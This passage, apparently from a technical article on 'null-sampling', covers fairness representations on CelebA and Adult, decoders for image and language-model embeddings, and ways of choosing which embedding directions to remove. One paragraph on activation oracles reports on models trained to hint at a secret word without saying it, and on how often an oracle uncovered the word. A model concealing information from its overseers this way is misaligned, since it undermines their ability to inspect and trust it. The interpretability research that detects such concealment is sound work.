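- for η > ½, all of D_opp and a fraction 2(1 − η) of D_eq.

CelebA labels both "male" and "smiling" as +1, so at η = 0 every man in the training set smiles and no woman does. At η = 1, every woman smiles and no man does. At η = ½, the training set is an ordinary sample. The test set is always the rest of the data, left unchanged.

They measured fairness as the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions, known as the demographic parity gap. If a classifier predicts smiles for 600 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the gap is 0.10. The last two columns below show this gap separately for smiling and unsmiling faces.

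| Training set | Model | Accuracy | Gap | Gap, smiling | Gap, unsmiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | Invertible network | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| η = 0 | Conditional autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| η = 0 | Plain network | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| η = 0 | Ln2L | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| η = 1 | Invertible network | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| η = 1 | Conditional autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
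| η = 1 | Plain network | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| η = 1 | Ln2L | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Ln2L has a perfect gap at η = 0, but a classifier that gives every face the same answer would also have three zeros in its row. Ln2L's 52% accuracy is about what that classifier would get if roughly half the faces smile. Ln2L could hardly have done better while removing gender, because gender determines smiling in its training data. By the inequality that Li and colleagues proved, features with no information about gender then have none about smiling. A small gap is therefore useful only if accuracy is well above that of a constant answer.

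The gaps at η = 0 also make the two new models look fairer than they are. In CelebA, women smile more often than men, and Zhang (2024), in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, reports that most smiling faces in the training data are women's. A classifier that recognised every smile would therefore have a gap above zero. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, point out more generally that when the true rates differ between groups, even the correct labels violate demographic parity.

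The table allows a rough estimate of this natural difference. Let δ be the share of women who smile minus the share of men who do. If about half of all faces smile, then

women's rate − men's rate ≈ ½(a + b) + δ(2 × accuracy − 1),

where a and b are the differences, women minus men, among smiling and unsmiling faces. At η = 0 the classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women, so any remaining bias should favour men, making a and b negative. For the invertible network the formula gives −0.20 + 0.66δ, which matches the published gap of 0.10 (in men's favour) if δ is 0.15. At η = 1 the bias favours women, and 0.245 + 0.64δ matches the gap of 0.33 if δ is 0.13. The autoencoder's figures give 0.13 and 0.14.

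Women probably smile about 14 percentage points more often than men in the test set. That difference offsets part of each model's bias at η = 0 and adds to it at η = 1. The invertible network's gap triples between the two settings, although its encoder is unchanged and the average of its last two columns rises only from 0.20 to 0.245. Kehrenberg and colleagues later described the imbalance of smiling between men and women in CelebA as not significant, but the 14-point difference is larger than either new model's gap at η = 0.

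By the same average, the autoencoder has less bias than the invertible network in both settings (0.135 and 0.075), even though its images are much worse. Both results probably come from losing detail. The autoencoder reduces 12,288 pixel values to about a thousand numbers at most. The detail it discards is missing from the images, and any signs of gender in that detail are missing from z_u. It keeps most of the information about smiling, since accuracy is only one point lower. The invertible network has to keep all the detail, so any signs of gender that do not end up in z_b stay in z_u, where a classifier can use them. The table has no error ranges, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but sharp null-samples are not evidence that a model has removed the attribute well.

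At intermediate values of η, the new models were slightly less accurate than the plain network and had smaller gaps. Kehrenberg and colleagues also tried attributes with more than two values: hair colour (three values) and the combination of age group and gender (four). For these, they measured the dependence between predictions and attribute with a correlation coefficient that is 0 only if the two are independent and 1 if one determines the other.

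### What changed along with gender

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in the invertible network's portraits, removing gender often also changed makeup and the length and style of hair. In all the examples they highlight, men's skin became lighter and women's became darker. Glasses often disappeared from men's faces.

They attribute these changes to correlations in the data, where makeup and long hair go with being a woman. Nothing in the training specifies that the label is meant to cover gender alone. The training objective also requires such changes, because z_u cannot be independent of gender if it encodes a skin tone that predicts gender. The direction of the changes fits this explanation too. Zeroing z_b replaces its contents with the average, so men and women should both move towards the middle, as their skin tones do. An average face has no glasses, because few of the women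 and only a minority of the men wear them.

An oversized reserved region could produce some of the same effects. If encoding gender takes only five numbers and z_b has twelve, the remaining seven can hold anything, including glasses. Zeroing z_b should then also change features unrelated to gender, such as the background or the direction of the light. Someone could test this by retraining the model with a smaller z_b and checking whether the glasses stay on while the gap remains as small as before.

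The changes could also come from the decoder. Even if skin tone is stored entirely in z_u, the decoder might lighten a man's face when z_b is zero because it has learned to render less masculine faces with lighter skin. A probe that predicts skin tone from z_b can help test this if it is trained and tested only on men. Across the whole data set, z_b would predict skin tone simply because it predicts gender. If z_b also predicts which men have lighter skin, it stores something about skin tone itself. Otherwise, the decoder is the most likely cause.

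Nobody has published these tests for the 2020 models. Correlation is a convincing explanation for the changes in makeup and hair length, which differ greatly between men and women in celebrity portraits. It is a weaker explanation for glasses and skin tone, and the published images aren't enough to tell whether it is correct. A more direct test would be to retrain on portraits in which men and women are similar in other respects. *Matched sample selection with GANs for mitigating attribute confounding* (2021) describes a way to choose such portraits by using an image generator's embedding to find matching faces. If skin tone stopped changing after training on matched faces, correlation would be the cause.

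Kehrenberg and colleagues regard the loss of lipstick along with gender as arguably desirable, but they expect other such changes to be harder to justify. Changes to skin tone are an obvious example. A lender who asked for gender to be removed from photographs would probably not want the software to alter a feature that people associate with race. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can itself create new bias. Null-samples at least make this kind of side effect visible, unlike a table of accuracies and gaps.

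### Census records and later work

The third data set, Adult, consists of US census records. The attribute was again gender, and the target was whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Kehrenberg and colleagues varied η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Their models were no more accurate than the baselines when the training data were close to balanced, but matched or exceeded the baselines' accuracy as the data became more biased. The models' gaps were generally smaller than the baselines' across the full range of η.

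They published no decoded rows for this experiment, which is a pity because a null-sampled row could be more precise than a portrait. Each column has a name, so an analyst could see, for example, that removing gender changed someone's occupation from nurse to clerk or added five hours to their working week.

Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) used a similar method in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*. In one of their models, an invertible network encodes a row of data, and training makes the first number of the embedding predict the sensitive attribute. The model then sets that number to zero, and a second invertible network, trained on one group alone, runs backwards to turn the edited embedding into a new row. Subtracting the original row from the new one gives a correction for each column, such as capital gain in the Adult data or the number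 of prior crimes in a set of criminal records.

The average corrections from several fair models often differed in both size and direction. One model might raise a group's test scores where another lowered them. Even on two overlapping clouds of points that differed only in their centres, one model moved the clouds together while the invertible one squashed both onto a line. So a side effect in one model's output may be specific to that model, and it is weak evidence about the data until other models show it too.

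More recently, *TabChange* (2026) used an adversary to train an encoder for table rows to discard an attribute, and trained a decoder to accept any value the user supplies for it. The method is meant to change one attribute and let related columns adjust, so it produces altered rows rather than neutral ones.

Few later papers use null-sampling, and there appears to be no independent study of how reliably people read the images. The clearest reuse is by the same group, in *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg et al., 2024), the retitled journal version of their 2022 work. In a good run, the digits decoded from the kept region had lost all their colour. In a failed run, the researchers could see from the decoded images that twos and fours were mixed together, whereas a low accuracy would have shown only that something was wrong.

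### Rules for reading null-samples

These experiments suggest several precautions. The most basic is to choose the examples at random and fix the choice before looking at any output. In the 2020 portraits, red frames mark what the researchers call "prime examples" of side effects. Such examples prove that a side effect occurs but don't show how often. With 60 random portraits, an analyst has a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a side effect that affects one face in twenty. It also helps to include equal numbers of men and women, and enough people with rare features such as glasses, because the removal of glasses is visible only on faces that had them.

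Counting the changes between images is better than judging them by eye. An analyst can run classifiers for makeup, glasses, hair length and smiling on each ordinary reconstruction and its null-sample, then report how often each classifier's output changes, separately for men and women. For skin tone, the average brightness of the skin pixels is enough, without a classifier.

These classifiers are also biased. Zhang gives the example of a model that recognised smiles in 95.4% of smiling women but only 70.1% of smiling men. If null-sampling made women's faces look more masculine, such a classifier could detect fewer smiles even though no mouth had changed. Ramaswamy (2021), in *Fair Attribute Classification Through Latent Space De-Biasing*, also found discrepancies in CelebA's labels and sorted the attributes into inconsistently labelled, gender-dependent and gender-independent groups. Changes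 in the gender-independent group are the most informative, because correlation with gender does not readily explain them. Training the attribute classifiers on equal numbers of men and women with and without each feature would also reduce their bias.

The analyst should also train a new classifier to predict the original person's gender from the null-samples. Cerrato and colleagues ran this kind of test on their corrected rows, using simple linear models and random forests. They recommend reporting the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. By that measure, removing the attribute brought very small gains. Stronger classifiers are also worth trying. In a two-dimensional example, Balunović and colleagues repeated adversarial training 100 times and found that it rarely hid the attribute, although a perfect solution existed.

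Finally, other people should judge the images without knowing what to expect. Kehrenberg's thesis describes the representation as one that people can assess qualitatively, but the 2020 experiments included no formal ratings. In a simple study, raters would see null-samples and ordinary reconstructions from the same decoder, mixed in random order, and judge the gender of the person in each original photograph. Using reconstructions rather than photographs prevents raters from spotting the null-samples by their blur. If the sample has equal numbers of men and women, guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and with 200 null-samples a score between 43% and 57% is compatible with guessing. If raters don't do much better on the reconstructions, the decoder itself has lost the gender information, and the null-samples are not evidence about z_b. The same raters could also mark smiles,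 glasses and makeup to check the classifiers.

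## Getting a decoder for a model that has none

Kehrenberg and colleagues could look at their null-samples because they had built both of their models to map embeddings back to images. Most encoders in use have no decoder. An image classifier produces class scores, a self-supervised network (one trained on images without labels) produces a list of features, and a language model computes a vector for each word or word piece at every layer. To null-sample any of these, an analyst has to find or train a decoder separately.

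These encoders lose information, so many inputs can share an embedding and the task has no unique answer. The set of all inputs with a given embedding is its preimage. The toy encoder in the first section keeps the difference between the upper and lower pixels but drops their sum. The preimage of (2, 1) is therefore every image with a redness of 8 and an upper pixel 8 units brighter than the lower one, from (8, 0, 8) to (10, 2, 8). The methods below differ mainly in which inputs from the preimage they return.

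### Searching for a matching input

Feature inversion needs no training. It searches for an image whose embedding is close to a target z, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did in 2015, by minimising

‖f(x) − z‖ + λR(x),

where R is a penalty on images that look unnatural. For a null-sample, z is the edited embedding. The search starts from random noise, computes the loss, backpropagates it through the encoder to the pixels, changes each pixel slightly, and repeats until the loss stops falling. This works with any encoder that has gradients, and the remaining distance between f(x) and z shows how close the match is.

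Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, point out that the result depends strongly on the random starting image. This happens in the toy encoder because only the difference between the pixels affects its output. Each step brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, so their sum never changes. With (2, 1) as the target and no penalty, a search from (5, 5, 5) ends at (9, 1, 8), while a search from (4, 4, 5) ends at (8, 0, 8). The overall brightness comes from the starting image, although an analyst might attribute it to the embedding.

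The penalty R has a similar effect. The result doesn't resemble a natural image without it, but some of what looks natural then comes from R. The search also has to run again for every image, which makes large comparisons slow.

### Training a network to reconstruct the input

Alternatively, an analyst can freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a large set of images, and train a second network to recover each image from its embedding. After this one-time training, decoding an embedding takes a single pass through the second network.

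If training minimises squared error, the best output is the average of the images in the preimage, weighted by how common each one is. For the embedding (2, 1), with all the matching images equally common, that average is (9, 1, 8), which is what the toy decoder produces. Averaging many sharp photographs with edges in slightly different places gives a blurred image. So blur in the output can mean that the encoder dropped the detail, but it can also mean that the reconstructor never learned to reproduce it.

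Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained such reconstructors for a range of current image encoders. Each reconstructor has four transformer blocks followed by layers that restore the resolution. Training used 115,000 photographs and took 6 to 24 hours on three A100 GPUs, so a small research group could use the method.

Allakhverdov and colleagues mainly compared SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, predict hidden parts of images and match the outputs of another version of itself. To score a reconstruction, they embedded it and the original image with a separate encoder and measured the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher at all four image sizes, from 224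 to 512 pixels on a side, and the largest p-value in any test was about 0.0002.

A small p-value shows that a difference is consistent, but a consistent difference can still be small. One of the two judges was a SigLIP2 model, which may favour images that preserve what SigLIP2 records, though the other judge, a CLIP model, gave the same ordering. SigLIP was also trained only on English captions, while SigLIP2 was trained on captions in many languages. The result is good evidence that more detail can be recovered from SigLIP2, but weaker evidence that the training objective is the reason.

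Allakhverdov and colleagues also compared several CLIP models, DINOv2, InternViT and SAM (a model that outlines objects). Encoders that take larger images gave better reconstructions, as did those trained on tasks about the image itself. But the effects of size and training task are hard to separate. The CLIP models produce 150,528 numbers per image, exactly as many as the pixel values they receive, while SAM produces 3.1 million.

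The reconstructor rescales the vector for each image patch to length one, because a few vectors in such encoders are unusually long. This matters for null-sampling because if an analyst zeroes part of a patch's vector, rescaling enlarges what remains, so the edit changes the kept region too. If the analyst zeroes the whole vector, it has no direction and can't be rescaled to length one. The best-known edit by Allakhverdov and colleagues, a rotation of the features that swaps red and blue in the picture, avoids this problem because rotations preserve length.

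### Generating many images from one embedding

A generator takes random noise as well as the embedding, so it can return a different member of the preimage each time. Teterwak and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their discriminator checks both whether an image looks real and whether it fits the embedding. They applied the GAN to a classifier's logits, the raw class scores that determine its prediction.

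The logits affect the generator through its normalisation layers. Each layer standardises its values y and then rescales and shifts them by amounts that depend on the embedding:

y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean) / (standard deviation) + β(z).

Small networks compute γ and β from z. The embedding therefore influences the image at every scale, from overall layout to fine texture.

The reconstructions from a classifier's logits preserved colours, textures and much of the background as well as the class. When Teterwak and colleagues changed only the noise, objects varied in pose, size and position. Images often flipped from left to right but not upside down, probably because the classifiers' training data included mirrored images.

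Four people compared reconstructions of 64 images with the originals. They preferred the GAN's reconstructions to those of an earlier trained decoder 87.5% of the time. They preferred reconstructions from a robust classifier (one trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input) to those from an ordinary one 76.5% of the time. Between two ordinary classifiers, ResNet and Inception, the split was 52.7% to 47.3%, which with 256 judgements is compatible with no preference. The earlier decoder scored slightly better than the GAN on a standard measure of perceptual distance (0.309 against 0.314, where lower is better). Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the earlier decoder's training, which minimised a very similar measure.

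Good-looking images can still have the wrong embedding. The researchers took images that each classifier had labelled correctly and fed the reconstructions back into that classifier. The robust classifier gave the reconstruction the same label 54% of the time, and the ordinary one 49.3%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would almost never succeed, so the generator had clearly used the logits. But about half the time, a different class now had the highest logit, even though the logits were all the generator was supposed to match.

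### The diffusion decoder and its reading rule

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They call it RCDM, for representation-conditioned diffusion model. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the embedding h of an image with the frozen encoder.
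2. Add a random amount of noise to the image.
3. Give the noisy image and h to the diffusion model, which predicts the noise.
4. Adjust the diffusion model to reduce the error in its prediction.

To decode an embedding, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with h as an input at every step. Different noise leads to different images. In the main experiments, h has 2,048 numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 512. These set the scale and shift in the normalisation layers throughout the model, as in the GAN. Training uses no class labels, but each encoder needs its own RCDM.

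The rule for interpreting the samples is that the embedding encodes what stays the same across them and does not encode what varies. A perfect generator for the toy embedding (2, 1) might return (8, 0, 8), (9.5, 1.5, 8) and (10, 2, 8). The redness and the difference between the pixels are constant and the overall brightness varies, so the rule correctly concludes that the embedding encodes the first two but not brightness.

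Bordes and colleagues used the rule to compare the main network in self-supervised models with the projector, a small network that follows it during training and is normally discarded afterwards. Samples from the main network's embedding kept even the pose and size of an animal, whereas samples from the projector's output varied much more. In line with this, probes classified images about 10 percentage points less accurately from the projector's output than from the embedding.

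The rule needs two precautions. A property that all the samples share may come from the decoder's training data, as when the sky is above the ground for every embedding. It counts as encoded only if it also changes when the embedding changes. With too few samples, a property can also look fixed when it is only common. If nine in ten of the images that fit an embedding show a dog facing left, seven samples, the number in the comparison above, would all face left 48% of the time, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the embedding fixes the direction.

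### Checking the samples against the embedding

The rule also assumes that every sample has the intended embedding. To test this, Bordes and colleagues passed the samples back through the encoder and ranked 50,000 validation images by how close their embeddings were to each sample's. The original image has rank 1 if its embedding is the nearest. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank, so a value of 1 is again ideal.

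| Encoder's training | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dino (self-supervised) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, with class labels | 5.65 | 0.69 |

A mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 implies that for at least roughly three in ten of the supervised network's samples, some other photograph was closer than the original. Bordes and colleagues attribute this to crowding. Supervised training gives images of the same class similar embeddings, so a small error is enough to bring another image closer, while self-supervised training pushes images apart. If they are right, the samples may still be close to the target in absolute terms. But larger decoder errors would also produce these ranks, so distances are more informative. For Dino and SimCLR, they show examples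 in which the samples are closer to the original than any image in the training set.

The reading rule is unreliable when the rank is poor. Suppose the samples show a dog on grass, on sand and in a living room. If the encoder maps all three to the original embedding, it doesn't distinguish these backgrounds. But if their embeddings differ, the encoder may well record the background, and the decoder may have failed to reproduce it.

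Bordes and colleagues concluded from varied samples that supervised embeddings appear oblivious to background and style. The supervised encoder is the one with the poor rank, so this conclusion is uncertain. Teterwak and colleagues also recovered much of the background from the logits of supervised networks. A network computes its logits from the preceding embedding, so the embedding must contain at least as much information as they do. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that the supervised embedding holds more information than the RCDM samples show.

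The decoder's training images matter too. An RCDM trained on ordinary photographs did badly on street scenes reduced to flat coloured shapes. Bordes and colleagues then trained another RCDM on such images with the same encoder, and it reproduced them almost exactly, which showed that the embedding already contained the information. It is therefore better to train the decoder on the kind of data under study, even if the encoder learned from something else.

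Bordes and colleagues did decode embeddings with some coordinates set to zero, but a null-sample has no original image to rank. An analyst can instead encode the null-sample and measure how far the result is from the edited embedding. If the distance is much greater than is usual for unedited embeddings, the picture doesn't show what the edited embedding contains.

### Collecting inputs for a language model

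For language models, researchers can look at the preimage directly, as a list of texts. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define it with a tolerance, because two texts rarely produce exactly the same vector:

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

Here D is a distance measure and ε is a threshold. They train a small decoder to write texts that could have produced z, and add noise to encourage variety. They then run every text through the original model and sort the texts by whether they fall within the threshold.

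One of the test models counts how often a letter occurs in a string. At an early stage, the texts within the threshold all had g as the letter to count, but some contained three g's and others four. After the next processing step, only texts with three remained. In the following layer, the count was still three, but the letter could be c or m. These texts show that the model computes the count and then discards most of the information about the letter.

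Running each text through the model guarantees that the accepted texts belong in the preimage, but not that the list is complete. If the decoder never generates a certain kind of text, the embedding will seem more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this in one of their tasks by listing every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary language. They also chose ε so that the lists showed coherent concepts, which gives the analyst some influence over the result.

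Instead of using a decoder, Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, stored about a million vectors from 4,000 texts and searched them for close matches, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. They applied this to single regions of the embedding in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. For one occurrence of the word "a", the matches in one region all had the same current word. In the other three regions, the matches shared, respectively, the preceding word ("under"), a position of around 118 in the text, and a topic (licences and permission).

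A region's preimage shows much the same thing as x_b, the image decoded from the reserved region alone, and finding it doesn't require setting anything to zero. But the search can find only texts in the store, and four thousand texts may not include the example that would show an interpretation is too narrow.

### Putting activations into words

Another approach trains a language model to describe the vectors, which researchers in this field call activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a model to answer questions about them. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, after the model's second layer, they add the activation v to the model's own vector h:

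h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle learned from about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of nearby words. Training took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without outputting it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle also accepts the difference between two activations, so an analyst could give it the full vector minus the null-sampled one, which contains only the content of the zeroed region. However, the formula divides by the length of v, so, like the image reconstructor, it enlarges whatever remains after zeroing.

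*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that text, as any language model could, rather than directly from the activation. The paper treats this as a reason that oracles are hard to evaluate. For example, an oracle that recovers a sentence about a nurse and guesses that the nurse is a woman has not shown that the activation encodes gender.

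Natural language autoencoders describe an activation without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor turns the paragraphs back into an activation. Both first learn from summaries written by another language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for writing text that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, and a penalty helps keep the text readable.

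The reconstructor provides a faithfulness check like the one for images. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text left out 20% to 40% of the variance. An attribute that occupies one direction among thousands could be in that remainder. If it accounts for 1% of the variance, the verbaliser can leave it out with almost no drop in the score, and zeroing it might not change the description.

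More training doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their test scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and about methods for solving mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They think this may be because details useful to a reader give way to details that help the reconstructor more.

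These systems can usefully describe at least some edited activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the intended result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. But descriptions can contain false statements, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that existing tests do not check what the text says an activation means. The method also takes a lot of compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

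### Which kind of decoder to use

An exact inverse is possible only if the encoder loses no information. Someone who can choose the encoder can train an invertible one. If an existing encoder discards information, its decoder can produce either a single best guess at the input or a range of samples of possible inputs, however much it is trained.

A deterministic reconstructor, which returns one best guess, is better for measuring the effect of an edit across many inputs. It always gives the same output for the same embedding, so any difference between the reconstruction and the null-sample comes from the edit. Attribute classifiers can then count the changes over thousands of pairs. Feature inversion can also measure the effect for a handful of images if both searches start from the same noise.

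A spread of samples is better for finding out what the embedding does not determine. An analyst can also use it to compare null-samples with reconstructions, but each pair should share the same noise, as in Teterwak and colleagues' tests of altered logits. Otherwise, after zeroing the colour in the toy embedding, they might compare (8, 0, 8) with (10, 2, 5) and conclude that colour affects brightness. With shared noise, the second image could be (8, 0, 5), and only the redness would change.

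Samples from an edited embedding may not vary in the attribute that the analyst removed, because a decoder trained on complete embeddings treats zero like any other value. The toy embedding (2, 0) specifies a redness of 5, so a good generator would give every sample the same medium redness. To see the full range of colours that fit the kept region, the analyst would have to train a decoder on that region alone or collect its preimage.

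For a language model, an oracle suits an analyst who already has an attribute in mind, while an autoencoder is better when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. When the answer matters, the preimage is also worth collecting, because its entries are real inputs that anyone can run through the model again.

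## Choosing which region to remove

A decoder lets an analyst see the effect of an edit, but if training did not reserve a region of the embedding, the analyst still has to decide what to edit. The embedding's individual numbers are often the wrong unit, because different lists of numbers can carry the same information and produce the same outputs.

### Why a single coordinate may mean nothing

In the toy embedding from the first section, z_1 holds shape and z_2 holds colour. Suppose the encoder rotates this embedding by 45 degrees and stores

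w_1 = (z_1 + z_2) / √2, w_2 = (z_2 − z_1) / √2.

If the decoder first reverses the rotation, every output stays the same. The red spot at the top, (2, 1), becomes (2.12, −0.71) and still decodes to (9, 1, 8). But setting one of the new numbers to zero changes both shape and colour.

| Edit | Shape and colour after rotating back | Decoded output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (9, 1, 8) |
| Set w_1 to zero | (0.5, −0.5) | (6, 4, 3.5) |
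| Set w_2 to zero | (1.5, 1.5) | (8, 2, 9.5) |
| Remove the colour direction | (2, 0) | (9, 1, 5) |

The last row is the null-sample the analyst wants. In the rotated embedding, colour lies along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2), and subtracting (w · v)v removes it. For a region with several perpendicular directions of length one, the edit is w − VVᵀw, where the columns of V are those directions. Zeroing coordinates is the special case in which each column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

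The same freedom exists in any network whose next layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix W. Rotating the embedding by R and replacing W with WRᵀ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Individual coordinates are more likely to be meaningful when the next operation acts on each one separately, as a ReLU does when it replaces negative numbers with zero. Training can also make coordinates meaningful. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' networks, a rotation that mixed the two regions would put gender into z_u, where the adversary could detect it.

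### What unlabelled data cannot settle

An algorithm cannot always find the right directions from the data alone. Suppose shape and colour are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. Then w_1 and w_2 are also independent and standard normal, so the images are not enough to determine which pair generated them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a much more general version. An embedding is disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as colour, changes only one part of it. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the factors' joint distribution while making every new factor depend on every old one. Both sets of factors can generate the same images, and an embedding that is disentangled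 for one set is entangled for the other. The result also covers distributions that a rotation would alter, such as a uniform distribution over a square.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem holds even with infinitely many examples, so more data does not help. It adds that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works on arbitrary data, but a method with suitable assumptions might still work on a particular kind of data.

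Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Most of the methods made the coordinates of the encoder's random draws less correlated, but the coordinates of its means generally became more correlated. The means usually serve as the embedding, so they are the numbers an analyst would edit.

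Choosing a region without labels therefore requires an assumption about the data or the network. The four approaches below make different assumptions, and each needs a control that could show whether its assumption is wrong.

### Coordinates that near neighbours share

Bordes and colleagues chose coordinates by comparing an image with its nearest neighbours. Their encoder was a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, and their main example was a photograph of a dog wearing clothes. They proceeded as follows:

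1. Find the images whose embeddings are closest to the dog's.
2. For each of the 2,048 coordinates, count how many of these neighbours have a value other than zero.
3. Set the most common non-zero coordinates to zero in the dog's embedding.
4. Decode the result several times with the diffusion model.

The samples showed a variety of clothes, with no dog and none of the original background. Only one dog among the neighbours wore clothes, so the coordinates that encoded clothing were usually zero and the edit left them unchanged. When the researchers wrote in another dog's values instead of zeros, the decoder produced that dog wearing clothes. The garments varied and did not match the original, which suggests that the unchanged coordinates encoded that clothing was present but not which garment it was.

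With a different picture of a dog, the same procedure removed the background and kept the dog, which then appeared in varied and unnatural settings. Replacing the values of the selected coordinates with those from another image gave the dog that image's background, but also a new pose. The selected coordinates therefore hold whatever the neighbours happen to share rather than a fixed attribute, and the analyst can learn what that is only from the decoded images.

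The procedure assumes that the embedding encodes a property by whether a coordinate is zero. This is plausible for a ResNet, which applies a ReLU and then averages over the image, so a zero means that the feature was not active anywhere in the image. But a coordinate that is non-zero in every neighbour can still distinguish them by its size, and the procedure would delete it as common.

The evidence consists of one clothed dog and one change of background. In the closest thing to a control, Bordes and colleagues reused the background picture and zeroed the least common non-zero coordinates. The breed changed slightly and the background stayed, so the choice of coordinates matters. However, they give neither the number of neighbours nor the number of zeroed coordinates, and they did not try zeroing a random set. Zeroing enough coordinates of any kind would presumably remove a dog. The pictures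 show that the remaining coordinates were enough to produce clothes, but not that dog and clothes occupied separate regions.

### Directions found from a known change

If an analyst can change one property of the input at will, the change itself shows where the embedding encodes that property. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue channels, and encoded both versions. They then looked for a single matrix Q that turns each patch's original vector f into its colour-swapped partner f*:

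minimise Σ ‖Qf − f*‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

The constraint allows only rotations and reflections. Since swapping the colours twice restores the photograph, the researchers also required QQ = I. A matrix that meets both conditions splits the embedding into directions it leaves unchanged (eigenvalue +1) and directions it reverses (eigenvalue −1). Similarly, swapping a single pixel's red value r and blue value b leaves r + b unchanged and reverses the sign of r − b.

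The reversed directions therefore form a region that encodes the difference between red and blue. Averaging an embedding with its transformed version, (f + Qf) / 2, sets exactly that region to zero. Allakhverdov and colleagues decoded the swapped embedding, not this average, but the same averaging turns any such self-inverse change into a null-sample.

Their second experiment came closer to zeroing. They weakened the blue channel slightly, with a coefficient of 0.9, and fitted an unrestricted matrix to the pairs of vectors. Its eigenvalues were either 1 or smaller than 1 in magnitude, so applying it repeatedly keeps the directions with eigenvalue 1 and shrinks the others towards zero. In the limit, this deletes a region. The researchers decoded the features after one, four, eight and twelve applications. If each application keeps 90% of the blue, twelve keep 28%, so the published images don't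 show complete removal.

This approach has an unusually good control because the right answer is known. The researchers swapped the colours in photographs that neither Q nor the decoder had seen in training, then encoded and decoded them. They also applied Q to the features of the original photographs and decoded the results. The two sets of images were nearly identical. The eigenvalues still clustered near +1 and −1 when the researchers dropped both constraints on Q, so the constraints had not created the two groups.

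The main limitation is that the analyst must be able to produce the changed input. Swapping colours takes one line of code, but no simple operation on pixels changes a person's gender and nothing else. A fitted matrix can also pick up associations between objects and colours. Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted one to pairs of grey and coloured photographs, and it gave grass, sky and skin plausible colours that were absent from the grey versions. The directions such a matrix changes may therefore relate to kinds of object as well as colour.

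### A partition learned without labels

Huang and Hahn divide the whole embedding into regions at once, without labels or altered inputs. They assume that many properties come in groups of mutually exclusive values. For example, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under", but not both. They also assume that different groups are roughly independent, and that the network gives each group its own set of perpendicular directions.

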